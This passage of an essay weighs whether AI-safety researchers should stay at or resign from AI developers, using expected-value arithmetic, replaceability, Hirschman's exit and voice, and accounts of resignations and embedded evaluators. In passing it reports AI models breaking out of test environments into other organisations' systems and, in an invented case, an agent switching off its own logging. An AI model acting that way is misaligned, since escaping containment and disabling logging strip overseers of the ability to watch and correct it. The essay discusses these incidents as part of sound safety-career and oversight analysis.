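Harm matters less in this example. For the harm to reach 0.25 points per person, the ten would have to add 2.5 points of risk between them, which is hard to imagine of ten obscure employees. But where a team achieves almost nothing, even a small harm exceeds the benefit. In the doubtful case, taking the job would do a little net harm even if the person had no other useful work to do.

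### What the average hides

Dividing a team's effect by its size gives each member an equal share of the credit. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this can lead people to make the wrong choice. In his example, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and four people on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be the fourth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place.

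The right comparison is between what happens if you join the rescue and what happens if you don't. Joining saves nobody, because the miners will survive either way, while going elsewhere saves ten people who would otherwise die. Sharing the credit makes joining look better because it counts 25 of the miners' lives as yours.

A safety team's later members usually add less than its first ones. If the hopeful team's total stays at 3 points but each new member adds four-fifths of what the previous one did, the first person contributes 0.67 points and the tenth only 0.09, although the average is still 0.30. After we subtract the same 0.06 for harm and the other job, the tenth person still does a little good by joining, but the twelfth would do slightly more good elsewhere.

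This arithmetic is why Shlegeris usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, and why he makes an exception for Anthropic. In a tiny team, though, the second and third employees might add more than the first, because one person can't watch an internal monitor day and night, investigate its alarms and argue with managers.

### When someone else would take the job

Parfit's fifth rescuer is a perfect replacement, and real ones are not. What people lose when a safety employee leaves is the difference between that employee's work and the work of whoever comes next. If *r* is the fraction of the effect that the replacement would reproduce, good and bad, then staying is better when

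(1 − *r*) × (benefit − harm) > *b*

In the hopeful case, benefit minus harm is 0.29 points and the next best job is worth 0.05.

| If the person leaves, the company hires ... | *r* | Loss from leaving | Gain from the other job | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an equal with the same concerns | 100% | 0 | 0.05 | Leave |
| an equal who spends half the time on product work | 50% | 0.145 | 0.05 | Stay |
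| nobody | 0% | 0.29 | 0.05 | Stay |

The two choices are equally good when *r* is about 83%. A replacement therefore has to be very similar, in aims as well as in ability, before the employee should leave on these grounds. (The half-time replacement in the table does no extra harm through the product work. If that work sped up capabilities, leaving would cost more.)

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applied similar reasoning to careers in general. He argued that some people would do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away than by working for a charity. Without them, the charity would probably have hired someone nearly as good, but whoever took the high-paying job instead probably wouldn't have donated the money. By this reasoning, a person's impact depends on what they contribute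 that their replacement would not. For a safety researcher at an AI company, that may be their concern about catastrophe.

Halberstadt relies on this claim when he urges worried people to take alignment jobs that someone just as good would otherwise fill. RationalElf, the commenter who pointed out that such a replacement would free the worried person for other work, thought the claim would be a reason to boycott the jobs if it were true.

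RationalElf took "just as good" to mean that the replacement would do the job just as well, which makes *r* 100%. But Halberstadt meant an equally talented person who would follow the employer's priorities, which could easily bring *r* down to 50%.

RationalElf doubted that the replacements would be very talented, partly from knowing people who worked on alignment at leading companies. Many of them seemed obviously flawed in some way, such as being unreliable or getting very little done for long periods. This is weak evidence, since one person's acquaintances may not be typical and every profession employs some unreliable people. But if strong candidates are scarce, talented applicants would be harder to replace, which would strengthen the case RationalElf was questioning for taking the job.

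Halberstadt also thinks worried people have far more influence on a company's decisions from inside than from outside. RationalElf agreed that worried employees' voices are quite important, but didn't think they obviously matter more than those of people outside, because most members of alignment teams don't speak up loudly and assertively. Some do, and RationalElf thinks some of those are having a huge impact. This suggests that a quiet researcher is easier to replace than an outspoken one with the same skills, though the outspoken one may not last long at an unconcerned developer.

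Halberstadt was writing about companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have plenty of applicants. An unconcerned developer might have no post to fill when a safety employee leaves. If one of its ten safety employees persuaded a manager to let them build a monitor, the job exists because that person wanted to do it, and it may disappear when they leave. In that case, *r* is close to zero. It would also be close to zero if the company hired a replacement under the same title but gave them only product work.

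Hiring a replacement can also reduce safety work elsewhere. If an equally worried researcher leaves METR to take the job, the company's safety work continues, but METR now has a vacancy. The person who left the company should also count any safety work lost because METR can't fully replace that researcher. There is no such loss only if someone along the chain of replacements had no useful safety work to give up.

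Ellen, who thinks safety research at these companies does net harm, objects to treating the choice to work there as an individual one. In the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a reader asked whether it would be better to have less competent people in such roles. Ellen replied by asking what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. He suggested that a whole community might then see a need to restrict the companies' work.

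His question suits an organisation that advises thousands of people, because its advice changes who would take the job instead. A single employee can't take credit for the effect of the whole campaign, just as the fourth rescuer can't take credit for saving a quarter of the miners. A boycott would also change little at a company that worried researchers already avoid, though it might remove the two or three who joined anyway.

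### The next best job

In a discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one reader asked whether the low-effort things safety staff can do without upsetting anyone are better than what they could do at another company. The reader didn't know, and thought it depended on the people. Halberstadt and RationalElf disagreed about whether safety staff should quit, partly because they had different people in mind. Halberstadt was thinking of people who had no other job in AI safety to go to, so *b* was close to zero, while RationalElf was thinking of people who could work at METR or Encode.

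The same correction for replaceability applies to the other job. RationalElf thinks probably only someone who cares about extinction can fill the posts at METR and Encode. If so, and if both are short of such people, most of the good a person did there would not have happened without them. A safety researcher who moved to Anthropic might do equally good work, but Anthropic has many applicants, so more of that work would have happened anyway.

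Greenblatt's 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much an advocate would have to achieve. The takeover risk is 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, so each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. An advocate who single-handedly made Plan A 0.13 points more likely would therefore lower the risk by 0.05 points, as much as the other job does in the hopeful case. To match the 0.29 points that the safety employee removes in the hopeful case, the advocate would have to make Plan A about 0.76 points more likely, which is a large effect for one person to have on an agreement between governments.

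Advocacy compares much better on Kokotajlo's estimates. He told Rodriguez and Cox that even Plan A would carry a catastrophe risk of roughly 15%. With the risk at 90% under Plan D, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by about 0.75 points. The gap in risk between Plans D and E can't be more than 10 points. If the team caused all of that gap, and we kept optimistic values for the other inputs, each member would remove at most 0.15 points of risk. An advocate could match that by making Plan A 0.2 points more likely. Two people with the same skills could therefore reasonably choose different jobs because they disagree about how dangerous Plan D is.

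Neither calculation accounts for how insiders and outsiders depend on each other. A monitoring technique that nonprofit researchers invent is of little use to a company where nobody will install it, and an employee willing to install such techniques can do little if none exist. If many people outside are already developing them and a particular careless company has nobody to install them, the first person to go there could make the outside work more valuable. This could raise *g* well above what it would be without that work.

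### Average staff or carefully chosen ones

The hopeful inputs are for an able team, whereas commenters on *Ten people on the inside* had doubts about ten randomly picked researchers. An able team might get more computing power, but its skill at gaining access and handling managers probably matters more because it affects both *m* and *g*.

Suppose an average team has a 20% chance of moving its company to Plan D and is responsible for 10 points of the gap when it succeeds. If the company's AI has the same 30% chance of being decisive as in the hopeful case, each of the team's 10 members contributes 0.30 × 0.20 × 10 / 10 = 0.06 points. That is a fifth of what a member of the hopeful team contributes. It also equals the harm plus the value of the other job, so it makes no difference whether an average researcher with those options joins.

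But average and outstanding researchers rarely have the same options. If the average researcher's next best job is worth only 0.02 points, joining the team is better by 0.03. If METR would hire the outstanding researcher, whose work there would be worth 0.15, the advantage of joining the team falls from 0.24 to 0.14. The best candidates for an unconcerned developer are therefore people who are much better at this job than at their alternatives, and they are not necessarily the most talented.

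An engineer who can find out where a coding agent's records are, get access without making enemies and keep a monitor running on a small budget might be invaluable to a team of ten, even without an impressive list of publications. A research nonprofit might have little use for those talents. A gifted theorist with no patience for office politics would probably do more good at the nonprofit.

People can also learn which kind they are by doing the job. Another commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that a safety employee's resignation may indicate how little they could achieve, because they knew more about the company than outsiders did. Outsiders shouldn't infer much from a resignation, since unpleasant colleagues or a better offer could also explain it, but the employee has better evidence of how much they could achieve there.

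Take someone who joins with a 50% expectation that the team will succeed. They think a team that is going to succeed has an 80% chance of getting a monitor running within a year, and that a team that is going to fail has a 20% chance. If the year ends without a monitor, the chance of success falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

With the other hopeful inputs unchanged, the job still beats the alternative, but by only 0.06 points instead of 0.24. A new offer worth more than 0.11 points would now justify leaving. If the monitor is running, the chance of success rises to 80%, and an offer would have to be worth more than 0.47 points to justify leaving.

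## What resignations have achieved, and when leaving does more good

Employees might leave for a better offer, but people who want worried employees to quit usually think that resigning publicly might restrain a company more than staying would. Several people have issued warnings when leaving OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is some evidence of what this achieves. There is almost no evidence for a developer that doesn't share their concern, because the departures of safety staff from xAI have had no known effect.

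### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they work for, belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice.

Complaints get much of their force from the threat of leaving, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they could lose. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, which leaves few people to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to lorries, and the managers hardly felt the lost business because the government covered the railways' losses.

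An unconcerned developer would be in a similar position, because it doesn't rely on its safety staff to make money. It might even be glad to see them go. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into exile. A threat to leave quietly would therefore give ten worried employees almost no bargaining power. A threat of loud resignation, in which they publicly state their concerns about the company as they leave, might give them some, because leaders who don't care about misalignment may still care what customers and recruits read about them.

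Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. A safety researcher who quits is as likely to die in an AI catastrophe as one who stays. Hirschman thought that when people can't escape a problem, it can make sense to leave and keep fighting it from outside.

### What changed after the departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that he thought the company was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for what that would involve. He suspected that others who left had similar reasons, and described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks.

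OpenAI's exit contract would have stopped Kokotajlo from criticising the company. Departing employees had sixty days to sign it or risk losing equity they had already earned, and it also barred them from revealing what they had signed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the events at which they could sell their equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though the equity made up most of his family's wealth. In May, the news site Vox published the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI promised not to take anyone's equity and dropped the ban on criticism for most former employees.

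None of the other departures led so clearly to a change. Kokotajlo had refused to sign a particular document, a journalist explained what was in it, and the company gave way within days. His resignation alone would not have been enough. OpenAI was already under criticism because Sutskever and Leike had just left. The change affected only what people could say after they had gone. The safety staff who remained got no more computing power or control over releases, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that same month.

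The effect on the law is harder to judge. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, which protects staff responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The letter may have helped, but the law's sponsor had already introduced an AI safety bill before Kokotajlo quit. The law would help a small safety team more than OpenAI's promise does, because it also binds Californian developers whose leaders are unconcerned.

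### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon reached far more people. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

Coxon had worked on pretraining, not safety. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because he considered Anthropic more cautious. His resignation did not reduce the number of people checking Anthropic's models, and it may have slowed the company very slightly. It is good evidence of how much attention an insider can attract, but it can't show what a company loses when one of its few safety staff leaves.

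*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced Coxon's announcement. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers privately admit fears that they tone down for the press. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He asked researchers at AI companies whether they would keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". He was asking them to speak up, and did not tell them to resign anywhere in the announcement.

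Two people who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed Coxon. Nolan saw this as the difference from earlier resignations, which had mostly been from OpenAI. Coxon's exit got people's attention, and his colleagues' support made the warning harder to dismiss as one man's grievance. Someone who resigned from an unconcerned developer would probably lack such support, because colleagues who agreed in public would risk their jobs. The news might also surprise people less, since Coxon attracted interest partly because he had left the company with the best reputation for safety.

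Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already wanted the government to regulate AI, and Congress has not passed such a law.

The timing of Coxon's announcement also helped a lot. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had contained OpenAI's agents and reported the break-in to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. Employees had already petitioned the US government, and both companies had paused some of their work. Five days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside the company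 about how far and how fast the race could safely go. The same warning in a quieter month might have reached far fewer people. It is hard to credit Coxon with any particular decision that politicians or companies made afterwards.

### Benton's new job and Robinson's essay

Coxon's resignation had one small effect that is easy to trace. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and was planning to explain his decision at some point. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that Coxon's announcement made him want to say more straight away.

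Benton was about to join METR. Like Coxon, he thought AI companies were on course to impose an unprecedented risk on society. He believed competition pushes all of them to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. But he was more specific than Coxon about what outsiders should demand. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself, to report near misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards.

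He thought such checks had to come early, because a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing, and politicians are unlikely to restrain something they can't see. His newsletter post making this argument got 183 likes, so his audience must have been far smaller than Coxon's. No law or company policy has followed from it. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face break-in when he announced his move, so he wasn't responsible for its access to OpenAI. If he achieves more than he would have at Anthropic, it will probably be through his work at METR rather than his resignation.

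David Robinson tried to reach the general public by announcing in The Atlantic, on 3 October 2026, that he had quit OpenAI. He had led the team that explains the company's models and their risks to outsiders, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. As Constantin reports, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He also argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

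Ezra Klein then interviewed Robinson for The New York Times. Josh Marshall, who distrusts both AI's promoters and those who predict catastrophe, recommended the interview in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. By Marshall's account, Robinson, who is not a programmer, had joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic much like Marshall, and what he saw there convinced him that he couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Marshall had been looking for somebody like that. Robinson may therefore have persuaded people who would never be persuaded by someone who had always worried about AI, such as Hubinger, although Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions in his three years there.

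OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company had already cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its most advanced training before Robinson's essay appeared. The incidents that led to those decisions, rather than the essay, probably prompted the other measures too.

Mowshowitz thinks resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. It has drawn attention, and in 2024 it helped to change a contract. But nobody has shown that a resignation caused an AI company to delay a model or a government to pass a law. The July petition, listed in the OECD's database of AI incidents as *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), didn't produce a law either. However, its signatories kept their jobs, so the companies lost no safety staff over it.

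### Who remains when the worried leave

Hirschman's argument about the railways also applies to safety teams, because the most worried people have the strongest reason to resign. Suppose that on a team of ten, two members put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 50%, three at 20% and five at 5%. The average estimate is 18.5%. If the two most worried members resign, it falls to about 10.6%, and if the next three follow, to 5%.

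After the most worried members of a safety team resign, a manager who asks the team how worried it is will get a much more reassuring answer, even though nobody has changed their mind and the AI is no safer. The people who remain may also be less inclined to investigate a strange result or insist on a delay. An unconcerned leader could then point out that even the safety team isn't very worried.

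In their November 2026 debate about alignment and slowing AI down, Herd and cousin_it considered how many departures would be too many. Barlark's summary reports the suggestion that, ideally, under 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies would quit loudly, along with a larger share of capabilities staff. If all the worried people left, only optimists would remain. The 5% figure is a judgement, and the summary gives no calculation for it.

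There is a case for a few public resignations by safety staff, rather than none or many. The public learns from the first few that insiders are afraid, but learns little more from later ones. Robinson remarked that announcements like his had become something of a cliché. Each departure also leaves fewer people to do safety work. There is more reason to want public resignations from capabilities staff, since a company that loses someone like Coxon loses none of its safety work.

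But the percentage is of little use to a small team. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, 5% of them is ten people. In a team of ten, 5% is half a person, so even one resignation would exceed the limit. The suggestion works better as a rule for the whole industry. The few public resignations should then come mostly from companies with large safety teams, and the ten people at an unconcerned developer should usually stay.

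The limit applies only to loud departures, but a quiet one leaves the same gap in the team without warning anyone. Most of the people Shlegeris has talked to about leaving AI companies left quietly. A quiet departure can still be worthwhile if the next job is better, but it shouldn't count as a protest.

A company can recover from such losses. Two years after the 2024 departures, OpenAI had a much larger safety team, and its safety tests had stopped the release of a model. But OpenAI is rich and famous, and it says it cares about safety, so worried people still apply. An unconcerned developer that lost five of its ten safety staff might never replace them.

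### Evaluators who work inside the company

Until recently, someone who left an AI company could no longer examine its unreleased models. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but are employed by another organisation, are beginning to change that. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The assessors that OpenAI admitted the following month can also publish independently, within limits.

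These arrangements make it easier to leave Anthropic or OpenAI. A safety researcher who moves to METR might still be able to inspect a company's most advanced systems, and could publish findings without depending on that company for a salary. The company also loses less when a worried employee leaves, since somebody else there may notice if a model misbehaves.

But evaluators can't fully replace employees. Evaluators report problems, while employees can install a monitor and keep it working. Evaluators also need people inside the company who know where to look and are willing to tell them. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had been METR's contact there. Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably send them away.

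An unconcerned developer probably wouldn't let independent evaluators work inside the company. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which asked for far less than office space and access to unreleased models. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny when it brought in METR to investigate an attack on another company. A less concerned developer might do the same after a similar incident, or if its customers, insurers or the law required it. Benton hopes that showing independent checks are possible will change companies' incentives, which could eventually make it harder for them to refuse.

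Until then, embedded evaluators widen the difference between the two kinds of company. A safety employee who leaves Anthropic may be able to do similar work from METR, but the safety staff at an unconcerned developer may be the only people watching for misalignment, and nobody outside could take over from them.

### Conditions that favour leaving or staying

A safety employee at an unconcerned developer can't settle the question by counting famous resignations. These seven conditions are more useful:

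- *Access to the decisive project.* Stay if you can examine the company's most capable internal systems, especially any that help to build their successors. Benton's warning that a company could lose control in secret makes such access very valuable. If the company has shut you out and won't let you back in, most of the case for staying disappears.
- *Past refusals.* One refusal could be down to a bad week or a tight budget, but a long series of them is informative. Tech Brew relays a report in The New Yorker that Superalignment, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, got only about 1 or 2%, on the oldest hardware. It is a worse sign if managers refuse requests that would cost them almost nothing.
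- *Freedom to speak.* Hubinger and Marks could warn the public without resigning, so they would have gained little by leaving. Someone who would lose their job for saying the same thing gains more, provided that their exit contract lets them talk. Kokotajlo had to risk a fortune to keep that right.
- *Product-heavy duties.* If you already spend most of your time patching up current models for release, your replacement would do much the same, and little safety work would be lost if you left.
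- *Colleagues left.* One departure hardly affects a safety team as large as OpenAI's, but it would have crippled xAI's in 2025. The fewer people who could take over your work, the stronger the case for staying.
- *Credible evidence to disclose.* Kokotajlo's dispute over a specific contract produced a change within days. Coxon's general warning reached many more people, but its results are harder to identify. If you know something specific that the public or a regulator doesn't, and the company won't act on it, you have a much better reason to leave loudly than if you would only be repeating that AI is dangerous.
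- *The next job.* Benton went to an organisation that needs his skills and does related work. That makes leaving more attractive than it would be for someone with no other safety job to go to.

Of these conditions, access matters most, because someone who can't see the dangerous systems can't make them safer, even if they have few colleagues. Evidence matters mainly in deciding whether to speak publicly when leaving, but it can also be a reason to stay a little longer if managers might still act on it.

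People are likely to apply these conditions less strictly once they have the job. Hirschman described how President Johnson's administration gave officials who doubted the Vietnam War a recognised role as doubters, which eased their consciences and made their objections predictable and therefore easy to ignore. He also noticed that officials could persuade themselves that the worse things got, the more they were needed. A safety researcher at an unconcerned developer could believe this for years, because it would sometimes be true.

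This is why Halberstadt recommends setting red lines publicly before starting. A useful red line is one a friend could check without relying on the employee's judgement. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because a developer that does not share the employee's concern is reckless from the start. An engineer could promise to leave if they still have no access to the main coding agents' logs after a year, or if product work takes up more than half their time for six months. A researcher could promise to leave if a manager orders them to delete a finding.

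Halberstadt wants these promises to be public, but a developer unconcerned about safety might not hire someone who had posted a list of what would make them quit. A signed letter to three friends would be nearly as hard to go back on as a public promise. Resigning together would give a protest more force, but in a small team it may be better if one or two people leave and speak out while the others stay to keep the monitors running.

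### Two invented employees

Bridget and Farid work on safety at different unconcerned developers, each with a good chance of building the most powerful AI. Both are unhappy and think their leaders are gambling with other people's lives.

| Condition | Bridget | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads the logs of agents that help train the next model | Lost access to the newest models eight months ago |
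| Past refusals | Managers refused a bigger monitor but kept the small one | Managers have refused four requests to restore his access |
| Freedom to speak | Can't criticise the company in public | Can't while employed, but signed nothing that would silence him afterwards |
| Product work | A tenth of her time | Four-fifths of his time |
| Colleagues | Three, none of whom could run her monitor | Eleven, several with similar skills |
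| Evidence | A few alarms, which engineers dealt with | Saw an agent switch off its own logging, and managers did nothing |
| Next job | A nonprofit with plenty of good applicants | An outside evaluator that can't fill the post |

Bridget should stay. If she resigned, the monitor would probably stop working within weeks, and she could tell the public little that Coxon and Robinson haven't already said. The nonprofit would hire someone almost as good. It is disappointing that her managers refused to pay for a bigger monitor, but they have let her keep the one she has. She should teach a colleague to run it, in case she falls ill and to make it easier for her to leave later.

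Farid should leave, because he can no longer do the work he joined to do and his colleagues could take over what remains of it. If all eleven of them had left, he might feel obliged to stay, but he still couldn't inspect the newest models. At the evaluator, he would fill a post that might otherwise stay empty.

How he leaves also matters. He knows specific and important things about the agent, but the details are probably confidential, and he could get into serious trouble for taking the company's files. He should talk to a lawyer before he resigns. SB 53 may protect him if he works in California and reports the danger to the authorities. He can then say publicly that he left because the company ignored a safety problem, without publishing its secrets. Investigators would know what to ask for, and his former colleagues could confirm the problem if someone with legal powers questioned them.

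Bridget's answer could change quickly if her company moved the training of its next model to a closed project and her monitor covered only last year's agents. She would still have a busy job and three colleagues who relied on her, and she could easily tell herself that she might regain access. If she had written to her friends before she started, promising to leave after six months without access, they would know when to ask her why she was still there.
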